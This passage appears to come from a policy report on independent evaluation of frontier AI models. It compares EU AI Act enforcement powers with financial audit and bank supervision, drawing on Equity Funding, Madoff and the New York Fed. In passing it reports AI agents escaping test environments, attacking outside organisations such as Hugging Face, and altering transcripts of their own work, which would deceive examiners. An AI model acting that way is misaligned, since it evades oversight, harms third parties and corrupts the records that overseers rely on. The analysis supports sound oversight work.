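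The criteria will be hard to apply, as METR's case illustrates. METR gives the AI Office technical assistance but depends on developers for access and computing credits. To have METR evaluate an OpenAI model, the Commission would have to consider METR's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably the credits, as shared resources.

Because METR assists the Office, part of the Office's knowledge of frontier models may come from an organisation whose access AI companies can end. This doesn't show that the companies influence the Office. METR advises the Office but doesn't decide cases, takes no money from AI companies, and has publicly criticised the ones it works with. An appointment under Article 92 would remove some of METR's dependence on these companies by giving it access on the Commission's authority, but it would still need their goodwill for the rest of its work.

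### What the code of practice promises evaluators

Most outside tests of frontier models will still happen by agreement between a developer and an evaluator. The main European standard for these tests is the code of practice. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* explains that signing the code is voluntary and that a provider can meet its obligations in another way. Developers that sign commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate models with systemic risk and to giving those evaluators adequate access, information and time.

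The code's main weakness is the word "adequate". The code gives a figure for time, 20 business days, but largely lets the developer judge what access the evaluator needs. The developer also chooses the evaluator. It can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. Repeating a test on a nearly identical model, for example, wastes the time of scarce evaluators. But the developer usually has the best evidence on whether the two models are similar, and an evaluator might decline because the developer offered too little access.

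Nobody could enforce these requirements before August 2026, and some evaluators had about a week or less for their work. The Office can now ask a provider how long each evaluator had and what they could see, then ask the evaluator the same questions. This check would take little effort and require no access to the model. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the Office's requests for information already covered "external evaluation".

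### The first four months

Mätzler reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. More than thirty providers received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists cybersecurity, safety and copyright as the subjects of the requests.

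The EU gained access to the most powerful models by negotiation. On 10 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5. He credited the access to "constructive engagement with Anthropic", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had given the model to a limited number of partners in June, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) pointed out the delay. By 10 September, ENISA also had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had presented only a week earlier.

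The Commission has had the power to demand access since August, which may have helped persuade Anthropic, but the dates alone don't show whether it did. The three months fit a familiar pattern in which one developer provides access to its model promptly and another takes longer. An order under Article 92 would have set a deadline.

Regnier took a sharper tone the next day, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes him telling AI companies to "get their house in order" and reminding them that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In October the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked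 how many incidents there were, how they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission has so far "only sent requests for information". The Commission has not announced an Article 92 evaluation of any model, so the broad access in the regulation remains untried.

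The companies may also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same doubt about models that escape a test environment. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

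At OpenAI, the exemption could exclude most of the evidence, because nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. The Commission could probably examine the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the rest, more easily. If the companies' reading prevails, an invited evaluator could examine internal models that the regulator cannot. The Commission's better argument is that a developer who sells a powerful model in Europe has to manage the risks from how it builds and tests that model. A court may have to decide whether that duty extends to a model the developer never sold.

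### What legal compulsion changes

Where the Act applies, a developer can't refuse an examination or control its scope. The Commission could have used Article 91 to demand the records that OpenAI kept out of the Hugging Face investigation, and Article 92 to demand access to the model. OpenAI and Apollo also disagree over how much of a training run Apollo may see. If Apollo were working for the Commission, a formal decision would list the models, tools and deadline.

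The Commission can also act before a release by temporarily keeping the model off the market. It can do this if it finds on first examination that the provider has broken the Act, and the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage. In AISI's place, the Commission could have demanded a correctly configured copy of GPT-5.5 by a set date and treated failure to supply one as grounds for a fine. A configuration mistake alone might not have justified delaying the launch.

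Publication is more complicated because a company may want to keep information secret. Once the Commission opens formal proceedings, the company may have to justify secrecy for each document and briefly describe everything it redacts. METR's table of missing evidence at Anthropic served a similar purpose. Unlike METR, the Commission can overrule a claim of secrecy after giving the company at least a week's notice.

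However, these rules don't require the Commission to publish what an evaluation finds, and it must protect business secrets. A regulator preparing a case also has reasons to stay quiet until the case is finished. The public could therefore learn less from a compulsory evaluation than it did from METR's voluntary ones, at least for the first year or two. The Commission, rather than the developer, would decide what to publish.

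Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large developers to have a third party audit their compliance every year from 2028. The audit happens whether or not anyone suspects a problem, whereas the Commission can choose whether to use Article 92. But the developer hires the auditor and can look for another if it dislikes the first. An auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to accept the access the developer offers, even if entitled to demand more. The Commission's experts don't need the provider to rehire them, although they may want other work from it. A yearly audit is also better for checking a company's practices than for examining individual models, which developers replace within months.

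A fine helps less when the examiner has to use the developer's servers. In the earlier example, a 30% chance of testing the wrong configuration left a 7.8% chance that a model with a clean result was dangerous. Suppose that a third of those wrong configurations are deliberate and that the threat of a fine prevents all the deliberate ones. The chance of a wrong configuration then falls to 20%. Of the 200 dangerous models, 160 get a faithful test, which 16 pass, and 40 are tested in the wrong configuration, where 36 pass. The 800 safe models also pass, so 52 of the 852 models with a clean result, or 6.1%, are dangerous.

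| What the examiner relies on | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|
| Trust in the developer | 7.8% |
| A fine that prevents all deliberate substitution | 52 ÷ 852 = 6.1% |
| Confirmation that the configuration is faithful | 2.4% |

Fines for negligence may make engineers more careful, so the real benefit could be larger than this. But the Office would gain more by using its power to inspect the servers than by relying on the threat of fines.

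The Office needs people who can tell from a provider's systems which model is running. It also needs tools that don't come from the provider, or at least the ability to check the provider's tools. The Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its model testing, but in November a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the European Parliament warned that the Act's most demanding obligations still rest on what providers declare about themselves. Their open letter, which Uuk summarises, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, such as those about computing power use and evaluation results. Without that capacity, the Office could still depend on the company's employees to interpret what it finds, even if it had the same access as they do.

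## Financial auditors who rely on the client's computer systems

Financial auditors have used evidence from their clients' computers for more than half a century. The client's system produces the lists of loans, sales and customers that the auditor tests, so a dishonest client can manipulate the evidence before the auditor sees it. Two American frauds, at Equity Funding and at Bernard Madoff's investment firm, lasted for years partly because examiners accepted the records that the firms' systems produced.

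### Equity Funding's false policies

Equity Funding Corporation of America sold mutual fund shares and life insurance as a package, in which customers borrowed against the shares to pay for the insurance. From 1964, staff inflated the accounts with loans that didn't exist, and from 1969 they also invented insurance policies. The company filed for bankruptcy in April 1973, within weeks of the first press reports. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), based largely on the bankruptcy trustee's findings, puts the false or inflated assets at $143.4 million. At the end of 1972, the company's insurance subsidiary had $3.2 billion of life insurance on its books, about $2.1 billion of it fictitious.

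Equity Funding raised cash by passing its false policies to reinsurers, which are companies that take on some of an insurer's risk. For each policy, the reinsurers paid it about 80% of the first year's premium. In later years, Equity Funding had to send them the premiums that the imaginary customer was supposedly paying, so it invented more policies to raise the money.

Staff made the main false entries by hand and used the computer to produce supporting detail. For the 1972 audit they needed a list of individual loans that added up to a false total. They had the computer print the real loans repeatedly until the list reached that total, leaving out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number. Every line on the list therefore matched a genuine file. If the auditors picked the same loan twice, staff showed them either a forged file or the file of another loan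 with the same balance and the same last three digits in its number. When the auditors wrote to borrowers for confirmation, staff addressed the letters for repeated loans to employees and friends, who knew what to answer.

They went further to hide a $24 million gap, claiming that American National, a Chicago bank, held bonds worth that amount for the company. According to the trustee's report, which the AICPA quotes, the conspirators rented a Chicago office under the name "American National Trust" and posted letters to it so that postal workers would get used to delivering the bank's mail there. When the auditors asked for the bank's confirmation, the company prepared the request with the false address, and an officer went to Chicago to receive it. He waited several days because the auditors had forgotten to post it. When it arrived, he apparently signed it and sent it back.

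A letter to the real bank, at an address the auditors had looked up themselves, would have exposed the false bonds. Contacting policyholders would have exposed the false policies, but auditors rarely did this at the time because a policy is a promise to pay, and companies seldom exaggerate what they owe. Five policies would have been enough. If auditors had picked them at random, in proportion to their value, the chance that all five were genuine would have been about 0.5%, or (1.1 ÷ 3.2)⁵. But they would have needed addresses from outside the company's files, or staff could have diverted those letters too.

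Asking the reinsurers would not have exposed the fake policies. The reinsurers were independent and honest, but they knew about the policies only from Equity Funding, so one could truthfully have confirmed that it covered the life of someone who didn't exist. An outside confirmation is useful only if the person giving it knows the fact from a source other than the client.

The AICPA's committee concluded that ordinary audit procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud. The details mostly support this conclusion, although an accountants' institute had an interest in finding its own standards adequate and the committee did not look into what the auditors had actually done. Staff apparently forged documents only when auditors asked for them, and the individual loan accounts did not add up to the total in the company's main ledger. Auditors who had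 printed their own list, with names and full loan numbers, would have seen the repeats.

Better evidence does not help when the auditor takes part in the fraud, as some of Equity Funding's auditors did. A jury convicted three of them of securities fraud, according to *United States v. Weiner* (1978), a decision by the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. One of the three, Marvin Lichtig, had supervised the audit's field work until 1968 and then become an officer of Equity Funding.

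### Software for deceiving examiners at Madoff's firm

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid existing clients with money from new ones and invented the trades that supposedly earned their profits. He confessed in December 2008. Between 2004 and 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and a European accounting firm acting for clients had reviewed the business at least five times.

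Two of Madoff's programmers, Jerome O'Hara and George Perez, wrote special software for these reviews. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Five Former Employees Of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities Found Guilty* (2014), the software produced records for a small subset of clients to make the business look smaller than it was. It also generated times for orders that nobody had placed and used random numbers to alter the details of trades. It changed account holders' names so that the firm would have an excuse if the SEC found none of the clients' shares at the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which holds securities centrally for American brokers. The original charges against the two men, in *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Two Former Computer Programmers for Bernard L. Madoff* (2009), also alleged that the software forged DTC's monthly reports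 for the accounting firm. A jury convicted both men in 2014, and an appeals court upheld the verdicts two years later (Fortune, 2016).

Madoff's software printed client statements for reviewers in a different format from the ones clients received. An examiner who had asked a few clients for their copies would have seen the difference. An AI examiner has a similar problem if the developer gives them a different configuration of the model from the one it serves to the public.

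The decisive outside check was with DTC. The programmers could change anything the SEC saw at the firm, but they had no control over DTC's computers. The SEC's inspector general, Kotz (2009), in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, told the US Senate that the SEC had an "excellent chance" of uncovering the scheme this way as early as 1992. Its staff came close to an outside check several times:

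| Examination or investigation | Outside source | What SEC staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | DTC | Got DTC's records from Madoff instead of from DTC |
| 2004 | NASD, the brokers' self-regulatory body, for trading data | Drafted a letter but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review |
| 2005 | A financial institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Learned that his account showed no activity in the period, and did not follow up |
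| Begun in 2006 | NASD, for his options on a particular date | Learned that he had none, and took no further steps |
| Begun in 2006 | The European firms he supposedly traded with | Drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

In 2005 the official who received the reply assumed Madoff had traded through a foreign broker, according to passages of the inspector general's report reprinted in the Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*. The next year, Madoff gave investigators his DTC account number under questioning. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later said, according to the ABA Journal. He expected them to call DTC the following Monday, but nobody did.

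Kotz found no evidence that SEC staff had financial or other improper ties to Madoff that influenced their work, and the staff had legal power to demand records. Their main failures were in planning, experience and evidence. The teams did not understand his trading well enough, and when they caught him in contradictions, they often just asked him to explain. Several private firms without that legal power decided against investing because the options trades he described were implausibly large and the firms could find nobody who had traded with him.

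Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his business, and Kotz concluded that this encouraged more people to invest. An AI developer can cite a weak examination in the same way, whether or not the examiner meant to give a clean result.

The companion report from the SEC's Office of Inspector General, *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), recommended that examiners always verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party. It also recommended giving examiners direct access to the databases of bodies like NASD, so that they would not have to request the data in writing each time. One team had believed it might face legal liability if it contacted the funds that channelled money to Madoff, so the report recommended that managers make clear they would support staff who pursued evidence. The SEC's examination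 office agreed to all 37 recommendations.

### How auditors may use a client's data

Auditors of American public companies follow standards from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its standard on evidence, AS 1105, and the international equivalent, ISA 500, let auditors use information from the client's systems only after evaluating its reliability. Under AS 1105, the auditor must test whether information the company produced is accurate and complete, or test the company's controls meant to ensure this, and must judge whether the information is detailed enough for the audit.

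Controls are the rules and software settings that prevent or catch errors, such as a requirement that a second person approve each change to a program. Testing them is efficient, because one reliable control can protect millions of records. But managers can get round them. At Equity Funding, people from outside the computer department had access to the machines and files, and the AICPA's committee thought the controls were so weak that auditors would normally have done more tests of their own. At Madoff's firm, an auditor might have found excellent controls over the ordinary trading software without learning anything about the programs written for reviewers.

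Auditors can also repeat a calculation independently, which catches errors in the client's software but not false data. Equity Funding recorded interest on its entire loan balance, including the loans it had invented. An auditor who recalculated the interest from that balance would have reached the company's figure. An AI examiner who runs a developer's transcripts through a new scoring program has the same problem, since the scores can be correct even if the developer has left out the worst transcripts.

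Outside confirmation avoids this problem if the auditor chooses whom to ask, finds the address independently, sends the request and receives the answer directly. Equity Funding's staff defeated confirmations by taking over the addressing of the requests. Under AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is considered more reliable than evidence from inside the company. Equity Funding's reinsurers were independent but not knowledgeable, because they knew only what the company had told them.

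In June 2024, the PCAOB added paragraph .10A to AS 1105, its audit evidence standard, to cover information that comes from outside the company but reaches the auditor through it, such as purchase orders and shipping documents. Auditors must find out where the information came from, how the company received and stored it, and whether the company modified it. They must then test the information for changes or test the controls over it. The paragraph applies to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The SEC made the mistake of relying on this kind of information in 1992, when it took the Depository Trust Company's records from Madoff instead of getting them directly from the depository.

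Accounting firms found the rule unclear. In July 2025 their representative body, the Center for Audit Quality, asked the PCAOB to delay it (*Letter to the PCAOB Requesting Deferral of the Effective Date*, 2025). The PCAOB kept the effective date, but its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) softened the rule. Auditors can now skip the separate testing if they conclude there is no more than a "remote possibility" that someone altered the information enough to make it unreliable.

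The exception is reasonable for thousands of routine purchase orders where little is at stake. It is riskier where the auditor's confidence comes mainly from the client's explanation of how it handles the data, because a client can give a convincing but false explanation, as Madoff did. Nobody yet knows how auditors will use the exception or how often they will fall short, because the first ordinary financial years under the new paragraph end in mid-December 2026 and there are no inspection results yet.

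The international standard is further behind. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026), the board that writes it, proposed a revised ISA 500 with a new definition of audit evidence and stronger requirements for evaluating whether information is relevant and reliable. The proposal deliberately sets out general principles instead of rules for particular technologies, which should keep it current for longer but leaves more to the auditor's judgement. Comments are due by 15 December 2026. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) gives the last quarter of 2027 as the target for the final text, and early 2028 for a revised ISA 505, the standard on external confirmations. The existing versions apply until then.

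### Testing a list in both directions

Suppose a company delivered 1,000 orders last year, and its computer gives the auditor a list of 1,000 sales. Fifty of the listed sales are invented, perhaps to help a manager reach a bonus target, and fifty real sales are missing because someone kept the money. The auditor would not detect either problem by comparing the number of sales with the number of deliveries, because both are 1,000.

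To look for invented sales, the auditor picks 60 entries from the list at random and asks the delivery company for its record of each one. Since 5% of the entries are false, there is about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) that the sample contains at least one. The test can't find a missing sale, however large the sample, because missing sales aren't on the list. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Rules for Auditors on Technology-Aided Analysis* reports that the PCAOB found some auditors had expanded their use of data analysis software. Such software might let the auditor check all 1,000 entries, which would expose every invented sale but none of the fifty missing ones.

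To find sales missing from the client's list, the auditor has to start with the delivery company's records, pick 60 deliveries and look for each one on the list. Five per cent of the deliveries are missing from it, so the chance of finding at least one of them is again about 95%. This test can't find invented sales, because they have no delivery records.

| Where the auditor starts | What the auditor looks for | Chance of finding an invented sale | Chance of finding a missing sale |
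|---|---|---|---|
| 60 entries on the client's list | A matching delivery | About 95% | 0% |
| All 1,000 entries on the client's list | A matching delivery | 100% | 0% |
| 60 deliveries in the carrier's records | A matching entry on the list | 0% | About 95% |

The carrier's records must be separate from the list. If the auditor instead gets a list of deliveries from the client's system, the system may build it from the same sales data and leave out the same fifty.

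Auditors have limited time, so they tend to focus on the direction in which they expect the client to cheat. This helped Equity Funding, because auditors expected an insurer to hide policies, not invent them, and did not usually contact policyholders. The AICPA's committee wanted auditors to test in both directions, from the policies to the premiums collected and from the premiums back to the policies. It also warned that contacting the policyholders on an insurer's list would never reveal a policy missing from that list.

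An auditor whose scope covered only Equity Funding's insurance subsidiary could not have finished even the two-way test, because it would have required records from a sister company. That company dealt with the customers and settled with the insurer in lump sums, so the insurer's books did not show which customer had paid which premium.

An auditor needs to check a developer's list of safety incidents in the same way. The auditor can pick incidents from the list and compare each description with the alerts, transcripts and staff messages from the time, to find any that the developer has understated. But developers have little reason to invent incidents, so the main worry is omissions. To find those, the auditor has to start with records that the company keeps for other reasons and check whether the incidents in them appear on the list. METR and Redwood did something similar when they traced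 messages back to transcripts at OpenAI, although OpenAI supplied both.

Random sampling works much less well here than for sales, because serious incidents are rare. If one agent run in 10,000 contains an incident missing from the list, a random sample of 60 runs has only a 0.6% chance of including one. The auditor would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance, and would still have to recognise the incident when reading the transcript.

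Sampling works better where incidents are common, such as among runs that staff stopped early, blocked attempts to reach the internet, or emergency password changes. If one in twenty of those involved an unlisted incident, a sample of 60 would be enough, as in the sales example. But this sample would include only events that a person or a security system noticed at the time.

It is also harder to agree on what counts as an incident than on what counts as a sale. If an agent uses a password it found in a file, the security team might call it a breach and the engineers a bug. A developer can shorten its list of incidents considerably by classifying such events as bugs. The auditor therefore needs a written definition before looking at the list, and has to apply it to the underlying records rather than rely on staff's labels. Auditors working under Illinois's SB 315 will probably need such a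 definition.

### When there is no bank to ask

Financial auditors can use outside confirmation because most of the facts they check involve someone other than the client. A deposit appears in the bank's records as well as the client's, and the bank has no reason to confirm money it doesn't owe. Customers can confirm sales, and the Depository Trust Company (DTC) keeps its own record of who holds which shares.

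No outside party keeps a record of how a closed model behaves in training. If a model learned to cheat in March and stopped showing it in April, the developer's checkpoints and logs may be the only evidence. The auditor can compare those records with each other, which is a good way to catch mistakes and careless fraud. Equity Funding's books contained many such contradictions. But a careful falsifier can keep the records consistent, and this has become easier. Equity Funding's staff used a computer to spread a year's false entries over the months, which would have taken an enormous amount of work by hand. A dishonest developer today could have a model write thousands of plausible transcripts.

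The AI model under examination may also falsify the records, whereas in an ordinary financial audit that risk comes from the client. AI agents at OpenAI altered the transcripts of their own work, so a developer can hand over false records in good faith.

The best reply to this objection is that some of the evidence exists outside the developer's systems. Customers have their own copies of their exchanges with a released model. Hugging Face could search its own systems for signs of the attack without relying on OpenAI. An auditor checking a list of incidents could start with complaints from companies like these and see whether each one appears on the list. This would work well for harm that reached outsiders, but it would not detect misbehavior confined to the developer's own computers.

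Cloud companies can confirm how much rented computing a developer used. Suppose a developer lists training runs that total 80 million chip-hours, but the cloud company billed it for 100 million. The auditor can ask what the other 20 million were used for. The explanation may be ordinary, such as customer traffic or failed experiments, but it would be hard to leave a large training run off the list without creating a gap like this. The bill would not show how any model behaved during that run.

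The cloud company also has to be independent of the developer. Equity Funding claimed to own $2 million of a Yugoslav company's debt, which Bishops Bank supposedly held for it. The AICPA's committee considered the bank's confirmation inadequate evidence because Equity Funding owned the bank. Google trains and runs its models on its own cloud, so a statement from Google Cloud about Gemini would have the same weakness.

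Only the developer's employees can confirm much of what happens during training. Former employees exposed the Equity Funding fraud. The SEC (1973) recounted that its Los Angeles office learned of the invented insurance policies from a Wall Street Journal reporter who had spoken to these employees. They could describe how the company had prepared false applications and entered them into its computers.

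Madoff's programmers are a less encouraging example. According to the 2009 charges, they told him in August or September 2006 that they would no longer lie for him, and one kept a note that read "I won't lie any longer." Madoff had a deputy offer them whatever they wanted. They took pay rises of about 25% and bonuses of about $60,000 each, and the fraud continued for two more years. The staff who know most may be guilty themselves or have a lot to lose by talking. An auditor can make collusion harder by interviewing several people separately and asking each for details that the records should also contain.

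When financial auditors cannot get enough evidence, their standards require them to qualify their opinion or decline to give one. If a developer asked an AI auditor to certify that training never rewarded deception, the auditor would often have to do the same, unless the developer's own logs and statements from its staff counted as enough evidence.

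## Resident examiners at banks and nuclear plants

American regulators keep examiners at the largest banks year-round, while financial auditors visit a client for part of the year. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) cites these resident examiners as a precedent for embedding evaluators in AI companies.

Julie Andersen Hill, a banking scholar who heads the University of Wyoming's law school, objected that bank examiners have far more power than the evaluators Amodei proposed, who could only investigate and report. Examiners at a large bank can order managers to drop a line of business or limit its growth. They can also force out the managers and, in extreme cases, close the bank. 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) relays these comments, which Hill made to CNBC. She acknowledged that these powers had not prevented major bank failures, and that critics often accuse examiners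 of getting too close to the banks.

The record of resident bank examiners is useful because they have the legal authority that invited AI evaluators lack. Where the examiners' judgement has still suffered, weak legal powers are unlikely to be the main reason.

### Deference at the New York Fed

Three federal agencies do most of the bank supervision in the United States. The Federal Reserve, the central bank, works through regional banks such as the New York Fed. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises nationally chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks.

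In spring 2009 the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study what had gone wrong before the financial crisis (Beim, 2014). Beim's report described a culture of groupthink, according to a ProPublica investigation in Common Dreams' *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). Managers decided by consensus and put findings through so many layers of review that little criticism survived. Examiners were afraid to contradict their superiors or make a mistake.

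Beim also found that the staff who managed the relationship with each bank had often been reluctant to press for changes. CU Times' *Fed to Blame for 2008 Financial Crisis* (2014) reports that some of the people he interviewed blamed the staff's lack of seniority, training, experience and confidence. One supervisor told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Regulatory capture is when a regulator drifts toward serving the interests of the firms it oversees. Senior Fed officers asked Beim to delete the remark, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014). He says they gave no argument, and he refused.

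Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump* describes how working inside a bank could make an examiner more lenient. Resident examiners relied on good relationships with bankers to do their work, and often believed that a "non-confrontational style" helped. A friendly banker can explain in five minutes which records exist and what they mean, but an examiner who has just criticised that banker may have to work it out alone.

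Beim relied on interviews, and people looking back on a crisis tend to see warnings more clearly than they did at the time. His report can't show how often deference changed a finding. But the New York Fed commissioned the report and its own staff supplied the criticism, which makes it more credible than a complaint from outside. Several of the causes he identified, such as inexperience and layers of review, would remain if examiners moved back to the Fed's own offices.

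### The examiner at Goldman Sachs

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in late 2011 to examine legal and compliance matters at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, but her superiors disagreed. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. She had secretly recorded some 46 hours of meetings and conversations. In 2014, ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published parts of the recordings, including one in which the leader of her team called a Goldman deal "legal but shady".

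The New York Fed said it had dismissed Segarra "entirely on performance grounds", not for raising concerns about any institution. It also said federal confidentiality rules limited what it could disclose. When she sued, the New York Fed asked the court to remove confidential supervisory information from the public version of her complaint.

Segarra lost her suit, which relied on a law protecting employees of banking agencies who report a possible violation of a law or regulation. In April 2014 Judge Ronnie Abrams ruled that Segarra's failure to connect her disclosure about Goldman with her dismissal was "fatal" to the case, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Denies New York Fed Employee Whistleblower Protection Over Firing* (2014). The docket in Justia's *Segarra v. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al* (2013) shows that Abrams declined to consider her claims under state law. The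 Second Circuit appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit in September 2015, agreeing in *Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of NY* that she had failed to state a valid claim.

Both courts ruled only on whether her complaint was legally sufficient, not on whether she was right about Goldman or whether the New York Fed had been too deferential. The recordings are better evidence of how the examiners talked about the bank, although Segarra chose what to record. A manager who overrules a new examiner may be protecting the bank or correcting a mistake. An outsider would need to read Goldman's policies and the examiners' working papers to tell which, and the law keeps supervisory records like these secret.

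The public learns more from METR's redacted report on Anthropic than from a bank examination. Bank examiners normally publish nothing about individual banks, so outsiders had heard little about disagreements inside the New York Fed until an employee recorded them.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. A trader in the London branch of the bank's chief investment office had built up such large positions that rivals called him the London Whale. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan, and the New York Fed had its own team there.

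A US Senate subcommittee's March 2013 report on the losses found that JPMorgan had not told the OCC how large and risky the portfolio had become. The bank left the portfolio's results out of routine reports and answered questions with combined figures and general assurances.

The OCC had also missed warnings available to it. The chief investment office repeatedly exceeded its own risk limits, and the OCC did not investigate. Some of the office's monthly reports stopped arriving, and nobody at the OCC noticed. The OCC did not question a new risk model that sharply reduced the portfolio's measured risk. When newspapers wrote about the trades in April 2012, the OCC at first accepted the bank's assurance that there was no cause for concern.

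Three years earlier, in 2009, a team of specialists from across the Federal Reserve had recommended a full examination of JPMorgan's chief investment office, but the New York Fed never carried one out. The Fed's inspector general found this, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in National Review. In 2014 a Senate committee heard that former employees had made troubling reports about the New York Fed's examination team at the bank (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 113-570*).

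The case is only modest evidence of capture. The OCC's readiness to accept assurances resembles the deference Beim described, but overworked examiners with no sympathy for the bank might also have missed the reports. The case is better evidence that a team can work inside a firm without seeing its most dangerous activity. An embedded AI evaluator working with one team could likewise miss a risky training run by another. Evaluators who keep a list of the reports and data feeds they expect could at least notice when one stops.

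### What the government's auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined the risk of capture at all three bank regulators. In *Large Bank Supervision* (2017), the GAO found that the Federal Reserve had not finished its system for managing risks across the organisation. The GAO thought this could limit the Fed's ability to deal with capture in its programme for the largest financial institutions.

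GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) examined the OCC, which then supervised institutions with $12 trillion in assets, and made nine recommendations. One was to consider more factors when assessing the risk of capture. According to regreport.info's *Over objections by bank regulator, GAO makes nine recommendations* (2019), the OCC appeared to agree with only one recommendation and disagree with five, and it took no clear position on the other three.

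After reviewing the FDIC's policies and examination papers and interviewing its staff, the GAO made four recommendations in 2020. One was that managers should explain in writing what examiners did about any high-risk area that was listed in the plan but not addressed in the final report. This would help a later reviewer tell whether examiners had checked the area and found nothing, or had dropped it. The FDIC neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, and the GAO judged that the FDIC's planned actions would address two of them.

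The FDIC also announced a three-year pilot requiring departing examiners to disclose their next employer. The GAO cautioned that too many restrictions could leave fewer people willing to become examiners, according to FinTech Futures' *GAO urges FDIC to stop examiners fishing for bank jobs*.

In 2024 the GAO found that the FDIC required the examiners in charge of large banks to rotate, but not the case managers above them. The OCC and the Federal Reserve rotated comparable staff every five years, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. Starling Insights recounts that the GAO also described FDIC managers overriding examiners' assessments without consulting them. If only the examiners rotated, the managers who can overrule them would have the longest relationships with the banks.

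The GAO was more positive about how the OCC handled serious concerns. OCC staff made decisions about them together and kept a record of disagreements between examiners and supervisors. If the New York Fed had kept such a record of Segarra's dispute and an outside reviewer could have read it, the recordings would have mattered less.

All these reviews looked mainly at whether an agency had protections against capture. They did not measure how many examiners had gone easy on a bank.

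### Studies of rotation, distance and later jobs

Economists have come closer to measuring leniency. State and federal examiners take turns examining many American banks, on a schedule the banks don't control. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi compared the ratings that the two sets of examiners gave the same bank. Federal examiners lowered ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. Banks also reported worse loans and higher capital ratios when the federal examiners were in charge.

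The design is strong because differences between banks can't explain the result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of friendship. State regulators also weighed the local economy differently and sometimes had fewer resources. The study found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they wanted jobs in banking. It supports alternating between two separate organisations more than it supports replacing one examiner with a colleague from the same office.

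Other research has found that supervision is more effective when supervisors are close to the bank. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after regulators closed local field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, relied more heavily on debt and became more likely to fail than similar banks in the same area. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) studied a federal supervisor of savings institutions that moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983 and lost most of its supervisory staff. The institutions it oversaw then took considerably more risk. This study shows the harm from losing experienced supervisors more than the effect of distance, since the new office was just in another city.

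Evidence is mixed on whether examiners favour firms that might later hire them. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) traced bank regulators' careers from their published CVs and found that more left for private jobs when enforcement was intense. This fits the idea that banks hire regulators who know the rules well, rather than a simple trade of leniency for jobs. But the study compared broad flows of workers, so it could miss an individual examiner who did a favour for a future employer. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) examined individual decisions at the US patent office and found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

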